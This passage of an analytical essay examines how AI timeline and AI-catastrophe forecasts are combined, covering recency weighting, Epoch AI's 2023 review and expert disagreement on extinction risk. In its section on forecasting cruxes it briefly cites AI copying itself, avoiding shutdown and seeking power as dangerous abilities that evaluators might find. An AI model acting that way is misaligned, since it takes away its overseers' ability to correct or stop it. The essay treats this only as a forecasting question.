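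The latest estimate also contains some noise. The commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues moved closer to Lifland's dates after a second look, and added that their own views "aren't that stable on reflection". Suppose people typically miss their own considered view by 2 years each time they state a date, and this view typically moves by 1 year between two forecasts. As a measure of the current view, the new forecast has an error variance of 4, and the old one has 4 + 1 = 5. The best weights are then 56% for the new forecast and 44% for the old one. If the considered view typically moves by 6 years instead, the old forecast's weight falls to 9%.

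When a person revises their forecast every few weeks, averaging their last few forecasts can be better than using only the latest one. But after an event as large as METR's report, it is better to use only the person's later forecasts.

### Weighting by age

A compiler can also keep every source but give old estimates less weight. With a half-life of *h*, an estimate of age *a* gets a weight proportional to

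0.5^(*a*/*h*)

Suppose W forecast 2031 three months ago, X forecast 2036 a year ago and Y forecast 2050 three years ago.

| Half-life | Weight of W | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Average date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 73% | 26% | 2% | 2033 |
| 12 months | 57% | 34% | 9% | 2034 |
| 36 months | 42% | 35% | 22% | 2037 |
| No reduction for age | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2039 |

The half-life of a forecast's weight should depend on how fast the evidence changes compared with how inaccurate a fresh forecast is. If a fresh forecast typically misses by *σ* years and a year's news typically moves it by *q* years, a forecast made *a* years ago has an error variance of about *σ*² + *aq*². For sources with otherwise independent errors, the best weight is one divided by this variance. That weight falls to half its initial value after *σ*²/*q*² years, which is four years if *σ* is 10 and *q* is 5, and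 one year if both are 10.

Neither number is well known, and *q* isn't constant. The AI Impacts medians moved by 2 years in the six years to 2022 and by 12 years in the following year. A half-life suited to the first period would have given old evidence far too much weight in the second. Any rule based on age also gives almost the same weight to a forecast from 1 November 2026 as to one from 10 November, although only the second could use METR's report. In such a case, splitting the records at the major event is cruder but more informative.

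Metaculus has used a rule based on order instead of age. It took each participant's latest forecast, numbered these from oldest to newest, and gave the *n*th a weight proportional to

e^√*n*

With 100 forecasts, the newest has a weight proportional to e^10 and the 50th to e^7.07, so the newest counts about 19 times as much. The newest ten have about 43% of the total weight, and the oldest 50 have less than 4%.

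The rule weights newer forecasts more heavily as more people take part. The newest of ten forecasts counts 2.5 times as much as the fifth, while the newest of 1,000 counts about 10,000 times as much as the 500th. The rule also doesn't account for the time between forecasts. If 100 people answer on the same afternoon, the last still counts 19 times as much as the 50th, and if nobody answers for a year, the weights stay the same. Platforms can change such rules, so the record of a platform's forecast should note which rule applied at the time.

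Giving recent forecasts more weight clearly improved accuracy in the comparison of averaging rules on Metaculus questions. But those questions had all been settled, and on many of them the last forecasters could probably tell what the answer would be. Nobody can yet do that for questions about AGI or extinction, so the benefit is likely to be smaller.

### Correcting for time that has passed

An old forecast usually gives some probability to years that are now over. If the event didn't happen in those years, the compiler can remove that probability and rescale the rest. With *F*(*t*) as the original probability of the event by year *t*, the corrected probability is:

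(*F*(*t*) − *F*(now)) / (1 − *F*(now))

Suppose a forecast gives an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2024 and a 60% chance by 2050. Out of 100 equally likely futures, the event happens by the end of 2024 in 10 and between 2025 and 2050 in another 50. Once 2024 has passed without the event, 90 futures remain. The event happens by 2050 in 50 of those, or about 56%.

The correction matters most for people who expected the event soon. The table shows the correction for the five invented forecasters, A to E, assuming AI still hasn't passed their test by the end of 2033.

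| Forecaster | By 2033, original | By 2050, original | By 2050, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 71% |
| C | 20% | 65% | 56% |
| D | 10% | 50% | 44% |
| E | 5% | 25% | 21% |
| Average | 25% | 62% | 54% |

Applying the formula to the averaged curve gives (62% − 25%) / 75%, or 49%, instead of 54%. This method also treats AI's failure to pass by 2033 as evidence about the forecasters. A gave only a 40% chance that AI would not pass by then and E gave 95%, so E gets more than twice A's weight. A compiler who considers one missed date a fair test of judgment can use 49%, while keeping the weights equal gives 54%.

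The formula requires *F*(now), which often has to come from a fitted curve. For a recent forecast of a distant date, *F*(now) is close to zero and the correction hardly changes anything.

A more serious limitation is that the correction uses only the fact that the event hasn't happened, so it can lower the probability for a given year but never raise it. It would have moved the 2016 survey's median later than 2061, while researchers surveyed in 2024 had moved to 2042 because of everything else they had seen. The correction is a minimum requirement for consistency and can't replace a new forecast.

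The same method can use more evidence if the forecast comes from a model. In November, Lifland and colleagues took their model, which generates many possible paths of AI progress, and kept only the paths on which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 that month. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher on those paths was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the dates were later, because the speed-up grew more slowly on the paths that remained. But the model had assigned a very low probability to such a large speed-up, so these dates rely on its rarest paths, and the team was still trying to work out what was wrong with the model.

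### What recency weights favour

Weighting estimates by age favors people who publish often. Suppose one person repeats a forecast of 2029 every three months, and another published a careful forecast of 2045 two years ago. If weights halve every year, the first forecast gets at least three times the weight of the second, although neither person has changed their mind. Silence may mean that a forecaster has lost interest or that nothing has happened to change the forecast. The best remedy is to ask forecasters whether they still hold their estimates, and to record when they last confirmed them. FutureSearch's tracker can't correct for this, because it includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts.

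Recent forecasts can also reflect a mood among forecasters. FutureSearch describes forecasters moving their dates earlier after ChatGPT, later when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were prominent, and earlier again as Anthropic advanced. A compiler who counted only the newest forecasts would have followed each shift. Some shifts may have been justified, but a forecaster who reasons well shouldn't expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. If they think there is a 90% chance that they will give an event 60% next month and a 10% chance that they will give it 30%, their estimate today should be 57%.

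This principle applies to probabilities and not directly to medians. Someone who gives AGI a constant 6.7% chance each year will always have a median ten years away, so their median date will move a year later every year. Forecasts that stay ten years away can be consistent, though critics sometimes mock them. A forecaster who expects to keep moving their median earlier has more to explain. According to thezvi, many of the November revisions look like people making up for not updating months before, and some forecasters now go too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

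New evidence is also mixed. Naam reports that the length of real tasks AI completes inside OpenAI, at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A forecaster who kept a later date in November may have seen both sets of data and found the OpenAI data more convincing.

A reasonable default for AI dates is to take each source's latest estimate for each milestone, correct it for elapsed time where that matters, and halve its weight for every year or two of age. The compiler should then repeat the calculation without age weights. If the combined date moves by several years, either the evidence has changed or the recent forecasts come from a different kind of forecaster. The most direct way to find out which is to compare the old and new estimates of people who have made both.

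## How much did the choices matter when ten AI timeline forecasts were combined?

*Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), written for Epoch AI, combined ten forecasts of when transformative AI or AGI would arrive. Epoch published the forecasts, the weights that eight of its staff gave them, and the averaging rules, so anyone can redo the calculation with different choices. Issue #7 of the newsletter *Future Matters* called the review the best existing summary of the subject and noted that readers could enter their own weights on the website. None of the forecasts is later than January 2023, so the results are not a current estimate.

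### Five models

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report compares projected computing power with several estimates of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. The estimates range from about 10²⁴ operations, the low end of the one based on a human lifetime, to 10⁵², the high end of the one based on all of evolution.

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors report, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, doesn't take into account what AI can already do. It treats AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next attempts are to succeed. The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. With one attempt a year from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it implies that the first year of research had a 50% chance of success, which is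 hard to believe. Davidson used more plausible starting values, and Open Philanthropy gives his central estimate as 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

The phase-transitions model uses the number of times the world economy doubled before each earlier change in how it grew, such as the shift from farming to industry, to estimate when the next change is due and whether AI will cause it. The insight-based model estimates what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and assumes that the rest will follow at the steady rate seen since 1945. In Anders Sandberg's model, the date of whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, depends on when the last of four requirements is met: computing power, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience.

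| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Published weight | Range of staff weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Insight-based | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |

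The ten forecasts do not all concern the same event, as Epoch AI acknowledged. Sandberg's model is about brain emulation, not AI in general, and its dates assume that emulation will eventually arrive. The blog Overcoming Bias quotes him as giving a 50% chance by 2059 on that assumption. This hardly matters when the model has 3% of the weight. With equal weights, though, someone combining the forecasts who gave emulation only a 50% chance of ever arriving would lower the pooled probability for 2050 by 2.5 percentage points.

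### Five judgments

The other five forecasts come from people who weighed the evidence for themselves. They are AI Impacts' 2022 survey of 738 researchers, the combined forecast of 314 Metaculus users, a forecast by the team Samotsvety, Cotra's personal forecast from 2022, and a forecast by Holden Karnofsky, who had written a series of posts on the subject.

| Judgment | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Published weight | Range of staff weights |
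|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 |

The forecasters didn't supply all these figures themselves. Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to the last two estimates and took the 24% for 2030 from that curve.

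Curve fitting also changed the forecast with the most weight. Samotsvety (2023) had already combined its eight members' estimates using the geometric mean of odds and got an 82% chance of AGI by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to each member's answers before combining them and got 89%, which is higher than six of the eight members' estimates. Two members thought there was only an 80% to 90% chance that AGI would ever arrive, because a catastrophe might prevent it, but a gamma curve always approaches 100%. Using Samotsvety's own 82% would lower the combined judgment for 2100 from 88% to 85%.

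### The weights

Eight staff members each estimated the probability that each model was essentially accurate and that each forecaster was well calibrated. Epoch AI rescaled each person's probabilities to add up to 1, then averaged them to get the weights.

Rescaling the weights to add up to 100% discards the possibility that every model is wrong. Suppose someone thinks that biological anchors has a 20% chance of being essentially accurate, semi-informative priors 11%, and the other three models 9% combined. That leaves a 60% chance that none of the five is right. After rescaling, the weights are 50%, 28% and 22%, the same as for someone who is certain that one of the five is right.

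The staff disagreed most about Cotra's biological anchors model, which one person gave a weight of 0.83 and another 0.14. Epoch AI described its team as split between people who favored inside-view models, which examine how AI might be built, and people who gave equal weight to outside-view models, which rely on historical patterns. The person who gave biological anchors 0.14 fit neither description, putting 79% of the weight on outside-view models. The person who gave it 0.83 also gave Cotra's personal forecast 0.47, the highest weight that forecast received, so Cotra's views dominated both groups in this person's weights.

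All eight people gave Samotsvety high scores, which Epoch AI attributed to their familiarity with the team and trust in its forecasting ability. Samotsvety cautions that its track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that are settled within 12 months.

### Why two averaging rules?

Epoch AI used a linear pool for the models because each starts from different assumptions. The reasoning is:

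P(TAI by year *t*) = Σ P(model *i*'s assumptions hold) × P(TAI by year *t*, given those assumptions)

This formula is exact if only one model's assumptions hold. The five models don't fit that condition well, because some describe different routes to the same result. Machine learning and brain emulation could both succeed, and either would be enough. If they were independent, with chances of 47% and 25% by 2050, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 60%, while their equally weighted average is 36%.

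Epoch AI combined the judgments using the geometric mean of odds. It reasoned that these forecasters had already considered everything they knew, so the task was to combine their information, not to choose between rival theories. The choice made almost no difference. With the published weights, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both give 57% by 2050.

The published median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. Epoch AI didn't merge the two groups. It described the models as roughly suited to forming a starting view and the judgments as closer to a final one. The judgments may already take the models into account, so averaging the two medians could count some evidence twice.

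### Changing the choices

The table below shows the results recalculated from the printed probabilities. The alternative rule is the geometric mean of odds for the models and the linear pool for the judgments.

| Calculation | Models, by 2050 | Models, by 2100 | Judgments, by 2050 | Judgments, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | 27% | 54% | 57% | 88% |
| Same rule and weights, printed figures | 29% | 51% | 57% | 88% |
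| Alternative rule, same weights | 24% | 51% | 57% | 85% |
| Equal weights | 20% | 44% | 53% | 86% |
| Most heavily weighted source removed | 11% | 24% | 55% | 87% |
| Each staff member's own weights | 16%–41% | 33%–69% | 54%–59% | 85%–92% |

The first two rows differ for the models because Epoch AI averaged its fitted curves, which don't pass exactly through the printed points. The difference is clearest for 2030, where the published pool gives 8% but the printed figures average 6%, because only one model gives a figure as high as 8% and it has half the weight. Flexible curves that match every stated point, which Adamczewski used for survey data, would avoid this problem.

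Weighting the models equally lowers their combined chance for 2050 from the published 27% to 20% and moves their median from 2089 to after 2100. Removing biological anchors has a larger effect because its 47% is the highest figure for 2050, and the next highest, for brain emulation, has very little weight. Without biological anchors, the three outside-view models largely determine the combined forecast.

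A different estimate from the semi-informative priors report could move the models' median past 2100, even with the same weights. Open Philanthropy gives the report's central estimate for 2100 as 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. Using 5% instead of 20% lowers the models' pooled probability for 2100 from 51% to 47%, and using 35% raises it to 55%.

The combined forecast from the judgments changes much less under the same tests. For 2050, the individual judgments all lie between 40% and 63%, so no set of weights can produce an average outside that range, and the averaging rules give nearly the same results within it. Samotsvety, the most heavily weighted source, is near the middle of its group, so removing it leaves a similar average. Biological anchors, by contrast, is at the edge of the models' range.

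This stability doesn't mean the judgments are accurate. The sources overlap. Epoch AI notes that Samotsvety's members were chosen partly for their performance on Metaculus and that Karnofsky drew on several of the models. The late end of the combined curve is also less stable than its middle. The published curve for the judgments reaches 90% in 2107, but the weighted average of the years in which the five individual forecasts reach 90% is 2140.

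### Did the method matter more than the weights?

Epoch AI warned that the models' combined dates were sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". The median years give this warning some support:

| Rule, with the published weights | Models | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted median of the medians | 2052–2064 | 2043 |
| Published pool | 2089 | 2045 |
| Weighted average of the medians | 2102 at the earliest | 2045 |

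The first result for the models is a range because biological anchors has a published weight of exactly 0.50. Half the weight is on 2052 and the other half is on 2064 or later, so any year from 2052 to 2064 is a weighted median. The eight staff members' weights for biological anchors average 0.52, however, and with that weight the median is 2052 and the other four models have no effect on it.

The average of the medians is a lower limit, and the true average could be much later, because the published table gives some medians only as "after 2100" or "after 3000". For example, a gamma curve through the semi-informative priors' values for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% in about 2450. Using that year instead of 2100 would by itself move the average to about 2200.

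The choice of weights can move the median about as far as the choice of method. If everyone had used the weights of the person most in favor of biological anchors, the linear pool's median would have been in the early 2060s. With the weights of the person least in favor, the pool would have given only a 33% chance by 2100, and its median would have been after 2200, as estimated from rough curves through the printed figures.

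For the chance by 2050, the weights matter more than the choice between the two rules that Epoch AI used. The linear pool ranges from 16% to 41% under the staff's different weights, while switching to the geometric mean of odds changes the estimate only from 29% to 24%. So the warning is right about averaging dates, which gives models with medians centuries away a large influence, but it is not right in general. For the judgments, neither choice matters much.

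Some of the published figures were too sensitive to assumptions to use, even in 2023. For example, the combined forecast from the models reaches 90% probability in the year 3022. About half its weight is on models with medians after 2100, so this date depends almost entirely on how those models' curves continue over many centuries.

### What time has overtaken

In hindsight, the weakest part of the review is the date from its most trusted model. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, argues that Cotra's general approach held up well but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Her model and a successor by Davidson projected that effective computing power (the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency) would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. The largest error was in software efficiency, which improved by about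 200% a year instead of the projected 30%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

A small difference in annual growth has a large effect when the total increase needed is this big. If AI needs a trillion times more effective computing power, getting there takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. The staff's weights couldn't correct the combined date for this error, because the staff had based them on whether the model's assumptions and method were sound, which they can be even when an input is wrong.

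Similar estimates had changed a lot before. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how Hans Moravec, who also compared computers with the brain, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Later models, including Davidson's, added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development.

Most of the judgments are out of date too. The AI Impacts survey's median moved from 2059 to 2042 by its 2024 edition, and the Metaculus median moved from 2039 to 2033 by February 2026. The published curve for the judgments reaches a 10% probability of AGI in 2025. If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2026, correcting for elapsed time lowers the probability of AGI by 2050 from 57% to about 51% and moves the median from 2045 to about 2050. The survey and Metaculus medians, by contrast, have moved earlier.

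The outside-view models are harder to judge. Semi-informative priors gives a 94% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2030, so its absence so far is only weak evidence against the model. Most of the new evidence concerns what AI can do, which the model leaves out by design. 80,000 Hours reports that a broad index of AI capabilities has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, but it also cites a METR rule of thumb that limits what such gains imply. Under that rule, among tasks that AI completes half the time on average, it always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest.

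Updating only the biological anchors model might change the combined median less than expected. The other four models contribute only about five percentage points to the pool's chance of arrival by 2050, so an updated version with the same weight would have to give at least an 89% chance by then to bring the pool to 50%. Even a version with a median of 2030 would leave the pool's median after 2050 if it gave more than an 11% chance of arrival after 2050.

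## What is lost when opposed views become one number?

Forecasts of catastrophe differ far more than 2089 and 2045, the two combined dates that Epoch AI left unmerged. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, the researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun believes it is effectively zero. The mean of the two estimates is about 50%, which would normally suggest an undecided forecaster, even though neither man is undecided.

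### Two camps

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and experts estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues list the medians:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10%–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49%–10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1%–4% |
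| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9%–14% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', though the wide intervals leave the true ratio uncertain. The mean of the two medians is 1.7%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.1%. Readers could mistake either figure for a shared belief that the risk is between 1% and 2%.

The same groups were much closer on whether AGI would arrive at all. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Rose Hadshar gives their forecasts of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 75% chance and the median expert 85%, although no more than 15 experts answered. For 2050, the figures were 21% and 46%. The groups also disagreed about what would follow. The median superforecaster put the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15%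 in at least one year before 2100 at less than 3%, while the median expert put it at 19%.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 experts in the field who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. The event they forecast was slightly broader than extinction, because it included a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

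| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median | Mean of the medians | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 0.10% | 25% | 13% | 1.8% |
| After the debate | 0.12% | 20% | 10% | 1.7% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly over the debate, but someone who saw only the mean might think the debate had reassured everyone a little. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public becoming more attentive to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The organizers chose these people because they disagreed, so we can't infer from the averages what experts in general believe.

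The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the strongest to be settled by 2030 is whether METR or a similar group finds that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI's capabilities, which dominate public debate, were weak cruxes.

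Most of the strongest cruxes differed between the groups. The concerned group's tended to be about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics would respond more to new lethal technologies or to demonstrations of AI seeking power. In the institute's numerical example, a concerned person at 25% might think an event has a 20% chance of happening, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it did or raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% might give a 20% chance to a different event, which would raise their estimate to 3.4%. The mean of 25% and 1% is 13%, but that figure doesn't show which events to watch for, or whether they would raise or lower it.

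Other answers from the two groups help to explain the gap:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, but the sceptics thought it would take about four centuries longer to displace humans than the other group did. The two groups' estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were fairly close. The thousand-year question also covered a halving of the population and very low well-being, so timing explains only part of the gap between their forecasts for 2100.

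The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the history of humans, whose arrival on most continents was followed by the extinction of many large mammals. Neither argument leads to 10%, so a combined estimate of 10% does not represent a moderate version of either.

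### The upper tail

A combined figure can also hide how worried the most worried people are. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, each respondent answered one of three questions about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Grace and colleagues report both the mean and the median:

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean | Respondents who gave at least 10% |
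|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so consistent estimates of extinction from loss of control would be no higher than estimates of extinction from AI advances in general. They were higher, which suggests that naming a specific cause made extinction seem more likely. But the mean was well above the median under every wording.

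We can estimate from the published figures how high the upper answers were. For the first question, half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. Another 3% gave between 5% and 10%, which adds at most 0.3 points. The 47% who gave at least 10% must therefore account for the remaining 13.4 points or more, so their average answer was at least 28%. If they had all doubled their answers, the mean would have risen to about 30% and the median would still have been 5%.

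The higher answers strongly affect expected harm, which is the probability of a catastrophe times the harm it would do. If every respondent has equal weight, the probability to use is the mean. In a world of eight billion people, treating the whole risk as extinction, the mean of 16.2% gives about 1.3 billion expected deaths, while the median of 5% gives 400 million. A compiler who uses the median to calculate expected harm is therefore assuming that the higher answers deserve much less weight than the mean gives them.

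The high answers don't seem to come mainly from people who had barely considered the subject. The median was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. This doesn't prove that the higher estimates are better, because people who are already worried may spend more time thinking about AI. Some people also answer 50% when they mean that they have no idea, and the mean counts those answers as real estimates.

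The median can also hide changes over time. All respondents were asked how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. On the direct question about extinction, however, the mean rose slightly, from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023.

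AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that nearly half of the 2022 survey respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10% or more. It also corrects readers who sometimes take "median 5%" to mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster. The same respondents gave extremely good outcomes an average probability of 24%. A summary that gives only the risk leaves out this estimate, which matters for any policy that would delay AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

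### The same total for opposite reasons

Suppose one forecaster sees a 90% chance that AGI arrives this century and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Another sees a 10% chance that it arrives and a 90% chance of catastrophe if it does. They disagree sharply about both steps, but both put the overall risk at 9%. Any average of their overall estimates is therefore 9%, and any measure of the spread between them is zero.

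Their disagreement becomes visible when AGI arrives. The first forecaster's estimate rises to 10% and the second's to 90%. With equal weights, the mean rises from 9% to 50%. If the compiler instead weights each estimate by the probability that forecaster gave to AGI's arrival, the result is 18%. A reader who saw only the original 9% could not have predicted either change.

Averaging each step separately can produce a figure that is plainly wrong. The two forecasters' average is 50% for AGI and 50% for catastrophe given AGI, and multiplying these gives 25%, nearly three times what either of them believes. The general relationship for two steps, *a* and *b*, is:

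mean of (*a* × *b*) = (mean of *a*) × (mean of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is the average product of the two answers' differences from their means. Each forecaster is 40 percentage points above the mean on one step and 40 points below on the other, so the covariance is −0.16. Adding it to the product of the means gives 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. To get the right answer from the separate steps, the compiler has to weight each person's conditional probability by the probability that person gave to AGI. This makes the conditional average 18%, and 50% × 18% = 9%.

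With more steps, the error can be larger and can go the other way. Suppose catastrophe requires four steps. A pessimist gives each step 90%, for an overall probability of 66%, and an optimist gives each 10%, for an overall probability of 0.01%.

| Method | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| Mean of the two totals | 33% |
| Product of the four average steps | 6% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the two totals | 1.4% |
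| Steps mixed at random, then the mean | 6% |
| Steps mixed at random, then the geometric mean of odds | 0.9% |

In the last two rows, the compiler picks the pessimist's or the optimist's answer at random for each step and multiplies the four answers. Eleven of the 16 possible combinations give a risk below 1%, while the one that uses only the pessimist's answers gives 66% and contributes about two-thirds of the mean.

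*"Dissolving" AI Risk*, a 2022 post by Froolow on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied this kind of random mixing to a six-step argument for AI catastrophe, using several people's estimates for each step. Most combinations implied a low risk and a few implied a very high one. Froolow summarized them with the geometric mean of odds, which gave a much lower figure than the ordinary mean.

One objection is that uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower the expected risk. When the steps are mixed independently, the mean of all the combinations equals the product of each step's average, which is 6% in the example. The fall from 6% to 0.9% comes entirely from using the geometric mean of odds instead of the ordinary mean. If the combinations are possible states of the world and only one is correct, the ordinary mean is the right summary, as it is for rival models.

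Random mixing also removes the correlation between each person's answers. In the example, this alone lowers the mean from 33% to 6%, because almost every combination pairs some of the pessimist's answers with some of the optimist's. Mixing is reasonable if people who are pessimistic about one step are no more likely to be pessimistic about the others. The adversarial collaboration suggests that they are more likely to be, since the two camps differed on several steps, apparently in the same direction. This is another reason to multiply each person's answers together before combining the results across people.

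Froolow's method is still useful for showing where the risk lies. If a few combinations account for most of it, it is important to find out whether we live in one of those worlds. A single figure, whether 6% or 0.9%, would hide that.

Readers also can't work out a person's estimate for each step from their total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates several well-known positions with sets of four probabilities. For the view that people simply won't build unfriendly AI, which it associates with LeCun, it uses 50%, 1%, 1% and 1%, which give a risk of 0.01%. The paper warns readers not to attribute these four values to LeCun, and many other sets would give the same total. The choice of format isn't neutral either, because in the adversarial collaboration the sceptics doubted that arguments with many steps were much use for forecasting, while the concerned group gave them more weight.

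### What the experts disagree about

A single forecast also doesn't show which question divides the experts. Karger and colleagues designed their Chicago Fed working paper to identify that question for forecasts about the economy. From October 2025 to February 2026, 69 economists and several other groups forecast American economic growth, employment and inequality, both unconditionally and under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

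The economists' unconditional median for annual growth was 2.5% for both the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. The other groups' medians for 2030 were almost the same, at 2.4% to 2.5%. In the rapid-progress scenario for 2050, the median was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among people working in AI companies and AI policy. The groups agreed on the unconditional forecast partly because everyone gave a low probability to the scenario on which they disagreed most.

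To separate the sources of variation, Karger and colleagues split the variance of the pooled forecast twice. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios, then divided the variance into a part within scenarios and a part between them. Each part was then divided into individual forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement among forecasters. These are the shares for economists:

| Outcome | Own uncertainty, within a scenario | Disagreement, within a scenario | Own uncertainty, between scenarios | Disagreement, between scenarios |
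|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

The second column of figures measures disagreement about what the economy would do at a given level of AI progress, and the last measures disagreement about how fast AI will progress. For growth in 2030, disagreement about the economy is about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI progress. Karger and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, which concluded that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics.

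The economists disagreed considerably about how likely rapid progress is. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario between 7% and 20%. But rapid progress raises their typical growth forecast for 2030 by only about one percentage point, so moving from 7% to 20% raises expected growth by only about 0.13 points. For people who think rapid progress would bring growth of 30% a year, a rate that some economists have discussed, the same difference in probability would change expected growth by more than three points. The result therefore depends on whom the researchers asked, and Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not represent the most extreme views in the AI industry.

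They also acknowledge that two people could imagine different AI systems when reading the same scenario, in which case some disagreement about AI would be counted as disagreement about economics. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, because the economists disagreed widely about which was more likely. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, and by a rough calculation the merger accounts for only about a tenth of the within-scenario disagreement on growth in 2030. The conclusion probably holds for these economists.

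On this evidence, most of the experts' disagreement would remain even if they all knew how capable AI would be in 2030. Studies of how quickly firms adopt AI, and of whether new jobs replace the lost ones, would probably do more to bring the experts together than better measurements of AI progress. A planner who sees only the 2.5% forecast would not learn this, and might look to those measurements instead.

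### The case for one number

Combining estimates still has advantages. Published risk estimates run from effectively zero to 99%, so anyone can support almost any position by quoting one expert. A combined figure makes this harder because the compiler has to include estimates they find inconvenient.

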